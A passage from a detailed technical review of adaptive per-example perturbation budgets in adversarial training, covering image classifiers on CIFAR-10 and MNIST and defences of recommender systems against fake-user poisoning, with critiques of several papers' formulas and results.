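In the methods so far, the model that is learning to resist attacks also determines how strong they should be. Yang and Xu give the second job to a calibration network, which learns only from unperturbed images. Their method, data-adaptive adversarial training, attacks the robust model as usual and then shows the result to the calibration network. Let s_i be the calibration network's highest class probability for the perturbed image minus its probability for the correct class. The budget for the next epoch is

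$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \min\left\{\epsilon,\ \frac{\rho}{s_i}\,\epsilon_i\right\}$$

where ρ is the overshoot that the method tolerates. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and an image of a bird has a budget of 8 levels. If the calibration network gives the perturbed bird a 50% probability of being a deer and 10% of being a bird, s_i is 0.4 and the budget drops to 4. If the figures in the next epoch are 40% and 30%, s_i is 0.1 and the budget returns to 8, which is also the cap.

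This answers the circularity objection better than a warmup does, because when the robust model fails against an attack, the budget shrinks only if the calibration network also misclassifies the perturbed image. But the two networks are not independent. The calibration network takes as input the features that the robust model extracts from the image, not raw pixels. If the robust model learns poor features, the calibration network may misclassify the perturbed image and shrink its budget for the wrong reason.

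Yang and Xu also offer a theoretical argument, based on two classes with Gaussian distributions. In their derivation, robust training makes the model treat all directions as equally variable, which tilts the boundary and increases clean error unless the data really do vary equally in all directions. But their formula for the robust solution doesn't contain the budget ε. At a budget of zero, robust training is ordinary training and should recover the true distribution, so the formula can't be right for very small budgets. It illustrates how robust training can distort a boundary, but it doesn't show how the damage depends on the size of the budget, which is necessary to argue for smaller budgets.

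With the cap on each image's budget at the usual 8/255, a ResNet-18 given data-adaptive training reached 88.31% clean accuracy and 48.89% accuracy against twenty-step PGD. Raising the cap to 10/255 lowered clean accuracy to 86.93% and raised accuracy against PGD to 51.72%. Some images evidently benefit from a budget above the usual one, but the extra robustness comes with lower clean accuracy even when budgets are adaptive.

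Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, also use a second network. They first train this "strategy" network with a uniform budget of 8/255 and estimate the margins of the images it classifies correctly. They use these margins to set budgets of 5/255 for the 40% of images with the smallest margins, 10/255 for the next 30%, and 15/255 for the remaining 30%. Misclassified images get a budget of zero. To save time, the final method sorts images by the network's largest output score instead of by distance to the boundary.

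Moderate-margin training also modifies the loss and trains the model to imitate a "teacher" network's outputs on clean images. The teacher is trained with a uniform budget of 6/255. The overall improvement therefore can't be credited to the budgets alone, but Liang and colleagues did vary the budgets separately. When they raised the cutoff score for the lowest group from 2 to 4, so that more images got the smallest budget, clean accuracy rose from 85.32% to 87.71% and accuracy against twenty-step PGD fell from 55.58% to 52.13%.

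The size of the smallest budget mattered much less. At 3/255, 5/255 and 7/255, clean accuracy was 85.15%, 85.32% and 84.77%. This fits poorly with the four-point picture, in which the budgets of the near points determine the boundary. If large budgets near the boundary were the main cause of the accuracy loss, raising the smallest budget from 3/255 to 7/255 should lower accuracy by more than half a point. The teacher may be masking part of the effect, because it steadies the model's outputs on clean images whatever the budget.

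### Larger budgets for robust images

The methods above mostly aim to recover clean accuracy by lowering budgets that are too high for some images. In *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian use adaptive budgets mainly to gain robustness. They raise the budget on images that the model already classifies with confidence:

$$\epsilon_i = \frac{8}{255}\,\exp(\alpha\, m_i)$$

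Here the margin m_i is the model's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class, so it runs from −1 to 1. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they set α to 0.58. An image with a margin of 1 then gets a budget of 14.3/255, one with a margin of 0 gets 8/255, and a misclassified image with a margin of −0.5 gets 6.0/255. In one ResNet-18, the budgets ranged from about 4.6/255 to 14.1/255. This method still attacks misclassified images substantially, whereas IAAT, MMA training and moderate-margin training don't attack them at all.

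The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. All the networks are ResNet-18s except the VGG-16 in the second row, and all the attacks use a budget of 8/255. Yang and Xu measured the figures for friendly training.

| Method | Clean, uniform | Clean, adaptive | Attack | Robust, uniform | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAAT | 83.20% | 87.26% | PGD, 1,000 steps | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| Customized, original labels | 80.32% | 87.91% | PGD | 36.63% | 38.59% |
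| Friendly | 84.66% | 88.26% | PGD, 20 steps | 47.83% | 46.52% |
| Data-adaptive | 84.66% | 88.31% | PGD, 20 steps | 47.83% | 48.89% |
| Moderate-margin | 83.50% | 85.32% | PGD, 20 steps | 52.69% | 55.58% |
| Margin-weighted (Fakorede and colleagues) | 84.10% | 83.78% | PGD, 20 steps | 52.72% | 56.25% |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because training settings differ between papers. For example, Cheng and colleagues list MMA training at 47.18% accuracy against PGD on a wide network, while Fakorede and colleagues report 57.12%.

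The first four methods in the table mostly improve clean accuracy, and the method that enlarges budgets the most improves only robust accuracy. Moderate-margin training, which shrinks some budgets and enlarges others, improves both kinds of accuracy. This pattern is rough, but results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, are similar. Data-adaptive training raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 92.74% to 93.82%, while margin-weighted training lowered it from 92.27% to 91.45% but raised accuracy against 100-step PGD from 55.67% to 61.81%.

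Fakorede and colleagues defend their rule with a theorem about two images attacked with the same budget. According to the theorem, the attack raises the loss more on the image whose loss was higher before the attack. Easy images, which have a low initial loss, would then produce weak training examples at 8/255, and a larger budget would make them more useful.

One of the proof's two assumptions is that the loss is linear across the whole ball, so that an attack raises it by ε times the size of the gradient. If this were accurate, a single step would find the worst perturbation and PGD's other steps would be unnecessary. The approximation gets less reliable as the ball grows, and this method uses balls with radii of up to 14/255.

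The proof also borrows a lemma that a higher loss always means a larger gradient. This holds for a simple linear classifier with two classes, but not in general. In a two-class model, the size of the gradient is (1 − p) times the slope of the model's score, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. Suppose one image has a p of 0.4 and a slope of 0.1, so its loss is 0.92 and its gradient is 0.06. A second image has a p of 0.9 and a slope of 2, so its loss is only 0.11 but its gradient is 0.2. A small attack raises the loss more on the second image, contrary to the theorem. Since slopes vary from image to image in a deep network, the theorem describes at most a plausible tendency.

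A second theorem is that a larger budget raises the worst-case loss for every image, which is nearly true by definition. Neither theorem shows that training on stronger perturbations of easy images makes a model more robust, so the case for fitting the budget to each image depends on the experiments.

Those experiments include another change. For the first 80 of 110 epochs, Fakorede and colleagues train with a uniform budget of 4/255, and only then switch to margin-weighted budgets. They introduced this phase to limit the loss of clean accuracy. Their additional results on a wide network help to separate its effect from that of the larger budgets:

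| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform 8/255 | 86.21% | 56.12% |
| Margin-weighted from the start, α = 0.58 | 84.39% | 58.71% |
| 80 epochs at 4/255, then α = 0.10 | 88.93% | 56.25% |
| 80 epochs at 4/255, then α = 0.58 | 86.82% | 59.18% |
| 80 epochs at 4/255, then α = 1.2 | 83.75% | 59.69% |

With α at 0.10, every budget stays between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255, so the last 30 epochs are close to ordinary uniform training. Yet this model has 2.7 points more clean accuracy than the uniform baseline, with the same robustness to PGD. The early phase at 4/255 therefore explains the higher clean accuracy. The margin-weighted budgets reduce clean accuracy, by about two points when α rises from 0.10 to 0.58.

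The early phase explains little of the gain in robustness. Without it, margin-weighted training still beats the baseline by 2.6 points against PGD, and adding the early phase increases that lead by only half a point. The gains against AutoAttack are similar in size.

It is unclear whether the robustness comes from matching budgets to images or just from using larger ones. A variant by the same researchers sets budgets from the spread of the model's output probabilities and never goes below 8/255. It reached 59.36% accuracy against PGD, slightly more than the margin-weighted version, so smaller budgets for vulnerable images don't seem to be necessary. A comparison is missing with a model trained for 80 epochs at 4/255 and then for 30 at a uniform 11/255 or 12/255. If that model matched the adaptive ones, varying the budget between images would be unnecessary.

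The early phase may also matter for the methods that aim for clean accuracy. Data-adaptive training sets ρ to 0.05 for the first 75 epochs, which allows only mild perturbations, and raises it later. Some of its gain could come from that schedule rather than from fitting the budget to each image. This is less likely for IAAT, which starts at the full 8/255 and whose average budget then rises.

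## The case for fitting the budget to each user of a recommender system

An online shop that trains its recommender system to resist fake accounts applies the defence to every customer, although an attack may change the recommendations of only a few. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving the Shortest Plank* that a large uniform budget worsens recommendations for users the attack would never have reached, while a small one fails to protect those it does reach. The paper proposes a separate budget for each user. Its experiments support the claim that per-user budgets protect better, but not that uniform budgets make recommendations worse on average.

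### Collaborative filtering and fake users

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's tastes from other people's behaviour. Its simplest form, matrix factorization, learns a vector for each user and each item. It scores each pair by the dot product of the user's vector u and the item's vector i, then recommends the items with the highest scores. LightGCN, a more elaborate model, also blends each vector with those of its neighbours in the network of users and items.

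A common way to train such a model is to compare an item i that the user has chosen with an item j that the user hasn't. The loss for the comparison is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(u\cdot i - u\cdot j)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is small when the chosen item scores well above the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested four poisoning attacks, each of which adds fake users equal to 1% of the real ones to promote five obscure items. Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, has 29,858 users and 40,981 places, so the attacker controls about 300 accounts. In the Random attack, the fake users interact with the promoted items and a random selection of others. In the Bandwagon attack, they interact with the promoted items and popular ones. The DP and Rev attacks compute the fake profiles by optimization. The attackers have no access to the model's internals.

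Zhang and colleagues measure an attack's success by the share of real users who see a promoted item in their top 50 recommendations, counting only users who had not already interacted with it. They average this share over the five promoted items, and it is zero without an attack.

The survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) lists three kinds of defence against such attacks: detecting fraudsters, adversarial training and certifiable training. Detectors usually depend on examples of earlier attacks or assumptions about what fake users look like, while adversarial training needs neither.

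### Adversarial personalized ranking

He and colleagues introduced the standard form of adversarial training for recommender systems in 2018, under the name adversarial personalized ranking (APR). The perturbation applies to the learned vectors:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ L(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\Theta+\Delta)$$

Θ is all the user and item vectors, Δ is the perturbation, and λ is the weight on the adversarial part. APR approximates the maximum by taking one step of length ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

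Suppose a user's vector is (2, 0), the chosen item's is (1, 0) and the other item's is (0, 1). The chosen item scores 2 points higher than the other, and the loss is 0.13. With a budget of 0.5, APR moves the user's vector to (1.65, 0.35), the chosen item's to (0.5, 0) and the other item's to (0.5, 1). The chosen item now scores 0.35 points lower, and the loss is 0.89. Training then adjusts the original vectors so that the chosen item would still score higher after such a shift.

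The attacker in this setting is limited by the number of fake accounts, and nobody knows in advance how far those accounts will move any particular learned vector. Researchers choose ε by trial, typically between 0.1 and 1.0. Because this ε doesn't describe what the attacker can do, the main argument for a uniform budget in image classification doesn't apply here, and there is little reason in principle to give every user the same ε.

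### Which users the attacks reach

Zhang and colleagues trained matrix factorization and LightGCN on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 epochs. Every 30 epochs, they checked which users had a promoted item in their top 50. Most users had none in any of the ten checks, and almost nobody had one in all ten. Most users who were affected at least once changed status several times, so a fixed list of vulnerable users would soon be out of date.

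A defender can't observe which users are affected, because the promoted items are unknown. Zhang and colleagues used each user's training loss as a substitute. When they grouped the users of LightGCN on Gowalla by loss, both the share and the number of affected users tended to fall as the loss rose. The users whose choices the model predicted best were the most likely to see a promoted item.

The proposed explanation is that fake profiles create false links between the promoted item and items real users like. A model that fits a user's history closely will also pick up these links. In one example, the vector of a well-fitted user had a cosine similarity of 0.757 to the promoted item, compared with 0.531 for a poorly fitted user.

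The evidence for this pattern comes from one model on one dataset, and close fit may not be the cause. People with conventional tastes are probably easy to fit, and they also share more items with fake profiles built around popular items. In that case, low loss could still help identify vulnerable users, but fitting them less closely wouldn't necessarily protect them. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that many low-loss users are unaffected by the attack.

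### A formula that contradicts its explanation

Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), is meant to give large budgets to users with low loss and small budgets to users with high loss. The budget for user u is

$$\epsilon_u = \rho\,\sigma\!\left(\left(\frac{L_u-\bar L}{\bar L}\right)^{-1}\right)$$

where L_u is the user's loss, L̄ is the average loss over all users, and ρ is a ceiling common to everyone.

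As printed, the formula does roughly the opposite. For a user with below-average loss, the fraction lies between −1 and 0, so its reciprocal is −1 or lower and the factor multiplying ρ is at most 0.27. For a user with above-average loss, the reciprocal is positive and the factor exceeds 0.5.

The table compares the printed factor with two possible corrections. Both reverse the sign, but only the first keeps the reciprocal.

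| User's loss relative to the average | As printed | Sign reversed | Sign reversed, no reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Reversing the sign alone gives well-fitted users larger budgets, but the best-fitted of them get the smallest budgets in that group. In both versions with a reciprocal, the budget also jumps from one extreme to the other at the average loss, so a tiny change in a user's loss could switch the defence almost fully on or off. Only the last column matches the explanation throughout. The reciprocal may have caused the mistake, because 1/x falls as x rises on either side of zero, which could make it seem that a lower loss always means a larger budget.

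The error is unlikely to come from typesetting, because the PDF and the web version of *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) contain the same formula. *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization* (Long, Chen and Chen, 2026) reprints it with the same sign and also describes it as giving higher scores to low-loss users.

The paper alone doesn't establish whether the experiments followed the formula or the written explanation, but the code that Zhang and colleagues released should. If the code follows the explanation, the formula is a misprint and the results are a valid test of their idea. If it follows the formula, VAT beat other defences while giving its smallest budgets to the users it was meant to protect, and the results would be evidence against their account of why it works.

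### How much protection VAT adds

The table gives the attack success for matrix factorization on Gowalla, with standard deviations.

| Attack | No defence | Uniform budget (APR) | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148% ± 0.030 | 0.201% ± 0.091 | 0.121% ± 0.028 |
| Bandwagon | 0.120% ± 0.027 | 0.184% ± 0.067 | 0.101% ± 0.038 |
| DP | 0.201% ± 0.020 | 0.034% ± 0.021 | 0.028% ± 0.007 |
| Rev | 0.246% ± 0.097 | 0.261% ± 0.063 | 0.103% ± 0.048 |

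A uniform budget defends poorly here, except against the DP attack. VAT does better than a uniform budget against all four attacks. Its improvement over no defence is small compared with the spread between runs for the Random and Bandwagon attacks, but more convincing for the Rev attack. On LightGCN, which is easier to attack, a uniform budget lowered the Rev attack's success from 0.718% ± 0.134 to 0.655% ± 0.141, and VAT lowered it to 0.456% ± 0.093.

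VAT more than halves the success of the Rev attack on matrix factorization, so that a promoted item reaches about 31 of Gowalla's 29,858 users instead of 73. The average item appears in 0.122% of top-50 lists, or those of about 36 users, because each list holds 50 of the 40,981 items. Without VAT, the attack lifts an item that nobody saw to about twice the average exposure, and with VAT the item ends up slightly below average. The difference would matter to a seller with an obscure product, but few customers would notice it.

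VAT's headline result is a 21.53% average reduction in attack success relative to the best competing defence in each experiment. That average includes experiments in which the difference was small. Against the Random attack on LightGCN, for example, VAT's 0.089% ± 0.054 is indistinguishable from APR's 0.090% ± 0.053. A method that removes noisy interactions did better than VAT in one experiment with the Random attack, and a detector based on a large language model did better in another.

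Zhang and colleagues also tested VAT against a version of the DP attack adapted to the defence. The attack succeeded for 0.033% ± 0.004 of users, compared with 0.049% ± 0.024 for the best competing defence. The ordinary DP attack had succeeded slightly less often against VAT, at 0.028%, but VAT's lead over the competition was smaller there. Their conclusion that VAT performs better against adaptive attacks than against ordinary ones therefore holds only for its lead over other defences.

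### Did the uniform budget make recommendations worse?

VAT is supposed to spare unaffected users the loss of accuracy that a uniform defence causes. To measure recommendation quality, Zhang and colleagues hid a fifth of each user's interactions and checked how well the system's top 20 recommendations recovered them. They call this measure HR@20, but a later paper of theirs gives the same figures as recall, so HR@20 is probably the average share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 20. The table shows the results for matrix factorization trained on clean data.

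| Dataset | No defence | Uniform budget (APR) | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (check-ins) | 11.35% ± 0.09 | 13.06% ± 0.06 | 13.42% ± 0.04 |
| Yelp2018 (businesses) | 3.76% ± 0.03 | 4.09% ± 0.02 | 4.11% ± 0.02 |
| MIND (news) | 1.20% ± 0.01 | 1.22% ± 0.01 | 1.26% ± 0.01 |

On all three datasets, uniform adversarial training improved recommendations on average. VAT's 12.36% average improvement in recommendation quality is measured against a system with no defence, and a uniform budget also achieves most of the gain on Gowalla and Yelp2018. On Gowalla, APR, which uses a uniform budget, gains 1.71 points, compared with 2.07 for VAT. The adaptive budget accounts for most of the improvement only on MIND, where the total improvement is 0.06 points.

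An average could hide losses among unaffected users if affected users gained enough to offset them. Zhang and colleagues report no separate average for the unaffected group, but their figures for the Rev attack on Gowalla imply that it also gained on average. Each of the five promoted items reached 0.246% of users in the undefended system, so the attack affected at most 1.2% of users. Uniform training raised HR@20 on the poisoned data from 10.70% to 13.13%, a gain of 2.4 points. Affected users could account for at most 1.2 points of that, even if every one of them had gone from no correct recommendations to a perfect score.

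Some users may still have lost out. Zhang and colleagues present two users, one exposed to the Bandwagon attack and one not. A uniform budget of 0.2 preserved the unexposed user's recommendations but failed to protect the exposed user. Raising the budget to 0.7 stopped the attack but damaged the unexposed user's recommendations. VAT protected the exposed user and improved the unexposed user's recommendations. This is the pattern we would expect if their argument is right, but two chosen users can't show how common it is.

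*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a second paper by the same six researchers, does report small average losses from uniform training, which it also tested on LightGCN. Uniform training raised recall on clean Gowalla data from 12.54% to 12.71%, but lowered it from 12.50% to 12.18% on data poisoned by the Bandwagon attack and from 12.99% to 12.78% on data poisoned by the Rev attack. These losses are larger than the spread between runs but much smaller than the losses of clean accuracy in image classification.

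The defence often helps here, probably because it reduces overfitting. The average Gowalla user has 34 recorded interactions with a catalogue of about 41,000 places, so a model can easily fit noise in the data. Perturbing the vectors during training discourages rankings that depend on the vectors' exact values. The objective also keeps the ordinary loss alongside the adversarial one, whereas the standard objective for images trains only on perturbed examples.

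The gains over undefended systems may be inflated, particularly in NDCG@20, a measure that gives more credit for placing the right items near the top. Undefended matrix factorization scored 7.16% on clean Gowalla data and 8.17% after the DP attack poisoned it. For LightGCN, the score rose from 8.27% to 10.10%. The attack's 300 fake users are unlikely to have improved the rankings this much. More likely, the undefended models trained on clean data were not tuned or trained as well as they could have been. VAT's 52% gain in NDCG@20 over undefended matrix factorization may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline.

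### Budgets that grow with a user's vector

The second paper sets budgets by the length of each user's vector instead of by loss. Its method, personalized magnitude adversarial collaborative filtering (PamaCF), starts from a mathematical analysis of a very simple recommender.

The simple recommender has one item, which every user either likes (r = 1) or dislikes (r = −1). User vectors start out scattered around rū, where ū is an average vector, and the item's vector v is the average of all the ru. The system predicts "like" when the dot product of u and v is positive. Zhang and colleagues prove that, after some ordinary training, an epoch of adversarial training leaves a lower error than another ordinary epoch would, provided that the scatter is small compared with ū and

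$$\epsilon < \frac{\min(\|u\|,\ \|\bar u\|)}{\eta\lambda}$$

where η is the learning rate. They prove the same for data containing fake users.

The effect of the budget is visible in a single update of a user's vector. For this model's loss, −r(u·v), the update works out as

$$u_{\text{new}} = \left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda\epsilon}{\|u\|}\right)u + \eta(1+\lambda)\,r\,v$$

The first term shrinks the old vector, and the second pulls the vector towards the correct side of the item. A larger budget shrinks the old vector more, so the pull has relatively more effect. With η = 0.1, λ = 1 and a vector of length 1, a budget of 5 halves the old vector, a budget of 10 reduces it to zero, and any larger budget reverses it. For a vector of length 2, the reversal starts above a budget of 20. Each user therefore has a limit that grows with the length of the vector, and in theory, a budget works best when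 it is as close to that limit as possible.

This analysis supports adaptive budgets less strongly than it appears to. Because of the factor 1 + λ in the update, adversarial training takes a bigger step than ordinary training even when the budget is almost zero. Part of its advantage after the same number of epochs could come from this higher effective learning rate. The case for large budgets also relies on upper and lower bounds on how much the error falls in each epoch. Both bounds rise with ε, which makes a larger improvement plausible but doesn't guarantee one.

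The limit is also far above the budgets used in practice. Zhang and colleagues tried learning rates up to 0.1 and budgets up to 1. With λ = 1, even the largest of these budgets breaks the condition only if u or ū is shorter than 0.1. The result that carries over to real systems is more general. They prove that, for any loss based on dot products, the largest tolerable budget rises with the length of the user's vector.

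For five Gowalla users in a matrix factorization model under the Random attack, each user's NDCG@20 improves as the budget grows, up to a limit that differs between users, and then falls sharply. This shows that one budget doesn't suit everyone, but five users are too few to establish that vector length is the right guide for setting it.

PamaCF's rule is

$$\epsilon_u = \rho\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|u\|-\overline{\|u\|}}{\overline{\|u\|}}\right)$$

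where the bar denotes the average length over all users. With ρ at 0.9, the value they used when testing other settings, the budgets are as follows:

| Vector length relative to the average | Factor | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The budgets vary much less than the theory suggests they should. A user whose vector is a tenth of the average length gets more than half of the average user's budget, although that user's theoretical limit is a tenth of the average user's. Zhang and colleagues chose the sigmoid to keep extreme lengths from destabilizing training. The user's budget also applies to both item vectors in each comparison, so the size of an item's perturbation can depend on which user the algorithm is training on.

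PamaCF probably gives well-fitted users large budgets, much as VAT was meant to, although VAT's printed formula would give them small ones. If the system already ranks a user's items correctly, lengthening the user's vector widens the gaps between scores and lowers the loss. Users with long vectors, to whom PamaCF gives large budgets, should therefore tend to have low loss.

The second paper doesn't include VAT among its baselines, but the two papers report the same figures for undefended systems and for APR, so their results are comparable. The table shows the success of the Rev attack. The second paper reports its figures as averages of five runs, with standard deviations.

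| Model and dataset | No defence | Uniform budget (APR) | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, Gowalla | 0.246% ± 0.097 | 0.261% ± 0.063 | 0.103% ± 0.048 | 0.079% ± 0.039 |
| Matrix factorization, Yelp2018 | 0.153% ± 0.025 | 0.098% ± 0.048 | 0.090% ± 0.049 | 0.045% ± 0.021 |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.718% ± 0.134 | 0.655% ± 0.141 | 0.456% ± 0.093 | 0.336% ± 0.061 |

PamaCF has the lowest average in every row, though its lead over VAT in the first row is well within the spread between runs. On clean data, its recall with matrix factorization was 13.48% ± 0.02 on Gowalla, 4.18% ± 0.02 on Yelp2018 and 1.30% ± 0.01 on MIND, slightly higher than VAT's on each dataset. Compared with the best competing defence, PamaCF reduces attack success overall by 44.92% according to the paper's introduction, but by 49.92% according to its results section.

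The advantage was less consistent on a third model, NeurMF, which replaces the dot product with a neural network. PamaCF lowered the Bandwagon attack's success from 0.887% to 0.168%, but it lowered the Rev attack's success only from 0.210% ± 0.077 to 0.186% ± 0.032. Uniform training roughly doubled the Rev attack's success, to 0.426%.

The average budget alone probably doesn't explain PamaCF's lead over uniform training. At ρ = 0.9, a user with a vector of average length has a budget of 0.45, and the search for APR's best uniform budget already covered 0.4 and 0.5. Shuffling PamaCF's budgets among the users would test whether vector length matters. If the shuffled budgets worked as well, the benefit would come from varying the budgets, regardless of which user gets which. The same experiment on VAT would show how much the direction of its formula matters.

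### Later attacks and defences

Long and colleagues, who extended VAT in 2026, argue that it has a "protection ceiling" because a large perturbation raises a vulnerable user's loss, which makes the rule treat that user as less vulnerable and shrink the budget before the effect of the poison is gone. This resembles the circularity objection to adaptive budgets for images, where a budget that depends on the current model can fall for the wrong reason. The argument assumes that VAT works as its paper describes, but under the printed formula, a rise in loss past the average would enlarge the budget.

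Their remedy, self-purification data sanitization (SPD), combines VAT's perturbations with changes to the training data. After each epoch, it selects the 1% of users with the highest vulnerability scores and replaces suspicious interactions in their histories with the model's most confident predictions. If SPD computes the scores with the printed formula, it selects users whose loss is just above average and misses the well-fitted users it is meant to find.

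On Gowalla, SPD reduced the success of the Rev attack on LightGCN to 0.026%, compared with 0.456% under VAT. On matrix factorization, replacing the interactions without perturbing the vectors raised the success of the Random attack to 1.643%, about eleven times the undefended figure. The combined method scored lower than VAT on clean Gowalla data, with an HR@20 of 12.75% ± 0.06 compared with 13.42% ± 0.04.

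This work does little to replicate VAT, because its figures for earlier defences match those Zhang and colleagues published, which suggests that Long and colleagues copied them. SPD's clean results on Yelp2018 are also identical to VAT's to the last digit, including the standard deviations. Two different methods would rarely agree so exactly, so these figures are probably an error and can't be used to judge how much clean performance SPD loses on that dataset. Long and colleagues did add a harder test, raising the share of fake users from 1% to 3%, which weakened VAT's protection considerably and SPD's much less.

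All four attacks in these experiments date from 2004 to 2021. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) describes a newer one that uses the defenders' min-max idea. The attacker designs fake profiles to succeed against the worst-case model within a perturbation budget, so that they are more likely to work on a system the attacker has never seen. A moderate budget worked best, because with a large one the worst-case model no longer resembles a working recommender. This kind of attack would test VAT and PamaCF harder than the Random and Bandwagon attacks, whose fake profiles follow fixed rules that don't depend on the model.

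## Does a standard budget change what an image shows?

Balaji and colleagues, like most supporters of smaller budgets, suspect that the usual ball around some training images reaches into another class. This could happen in two ways. If the balls around two images with different labels overlap, no classifier can satisfy the training objective, because an image in the overlap would need both labels. If a ball contains an altered image that people would label differently, a classifier can satisfy the objective only by giving an answer that people consider wrong. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, there is no sign that the balls around differently labelled images in the dataset overlap. There is some evidence that people no longer recognise some altered images, but only for a small minority of photographs.

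### The distance between classes

Two balls of radius 8/255 can overlap only if their centres are within 16/255 of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four image datasets for the closest pair of images with different labels. In the CIFAR-10 training set, that pair is 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54/255, which is more than three times the distance at which the balls would meet. The closest differently labelled pair of a test image and a training image is slightly further apart, at 56/255.

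They prove that when classes are separated in this way, a robust and accurate classifier exists. It gives each image the label of the nearest class. If the classes are at least 54/255 apart, an attacker who changes an image by 8/255 leaves it within 8/255 of its own class and at least 46/255 from every other, so the label stays the same. The argument works for any budget below 27/255, which is half the separation.

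Real networks can also satisfy the objective. Yang and colleagues trained one on the CIFAR-10 test images themselves, and it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% under attack at 0.031, or about 8/255. This result doesn't measure performance on new images, but it shows that an ordinary architecture can fit robust balls around nearly all 10,000 test images. When they ran adversarial training normally, the network reached about 93% accuracy against ten-step PGD on its training images, but only 43.51% on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also locates the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

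Separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it has little to do with the classes. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement after assigning the labels at random:

| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Closest pair, real labels | Closest pair, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

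The real-label figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes) exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. With random labels, CIFAR-10 classes are still 32/255 apart. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label is almost the same with real labels (0.479) as with random ones (0.476). The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest of 3,072 differences in pixel values, so two photographs are close only if they nearly match everywhere. By the same proof, some classifier gives each CIFAR-10 image its random label and resists every attack of 8/255, so separation guarantees that some classifier fits the objective but not that its labels make sense.

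A finite sample also can't rule out that the full range of possible photographs includes a cat and a dog within 16/255 of each other, even though no such pair turned up among 60,000 images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that such pairs must be rare if the test set contains none. That is a fair answer for photographs, but an attacker can construct any image in the ball around a photograph, including ones that no camera would produce, and some of those may show something other than the original subject.

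### Digits that turn into other digits

In MNIST, the closest two images of different digits are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them do not overlap. Even so, changes that stay within such a ball can lead people to read a different digit. The evidence comes from two papers by the same five researchers, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). They looked for perturbations that change the true label while the model's answer stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

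Their algorithm takes a test digit and searches the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changes each pixel's value in the original towards that of the match, as far as the budget permits. The algorithm uses no classifier, so the altered digits do not depend on the model being tested. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

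| Budget | Automated attack | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 21% is probably too high by the 70% rule. The 2019 paper's table also gives 21%, but according to its text, only 14 of the 100 digits met the threshold and 74 kept their old label. The 21% may count every digit whose most common answer changed, even if the labellers were split.

A budget of 0.3 is common for MNIST, although Yang and colleagues used 0.1, and 0.4 is larger than usual. A budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 76 levels, almost ten times as much as a budget of 8/255 allows. Researchers use such large budgets on MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a model can undo most changes by rounding each pixel to black or white.

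Models trained to resist perturbations kept predicting the original label even when people no longer did. On the automated examples at 0.3 that people had relabeled, a PGD-trained model never predicted the new label, while an undefended one did 33% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a model with a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy at a budget of 0.4. It matched people's labels on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The guarantee is correct, but it covers the original label, which was often wrong for the altered image. Models trained with larger budgets did worse on this test, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

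These results don't directly apply to photographs at the standard budget. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite label changes only at 25/255 and 32/255, three to four times the usual budget. For ImageNet, they cite a perturbation of 16/255, four times the RobustBench budget, that makes a cat look like a shower curtain.

The MNIST experiments do favour adaptive budgets in one respect. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others, and they warn that a consistent budget for all the data may be hard to set. Tramèr and colleagues make the idea precise with a separate limit for each image:

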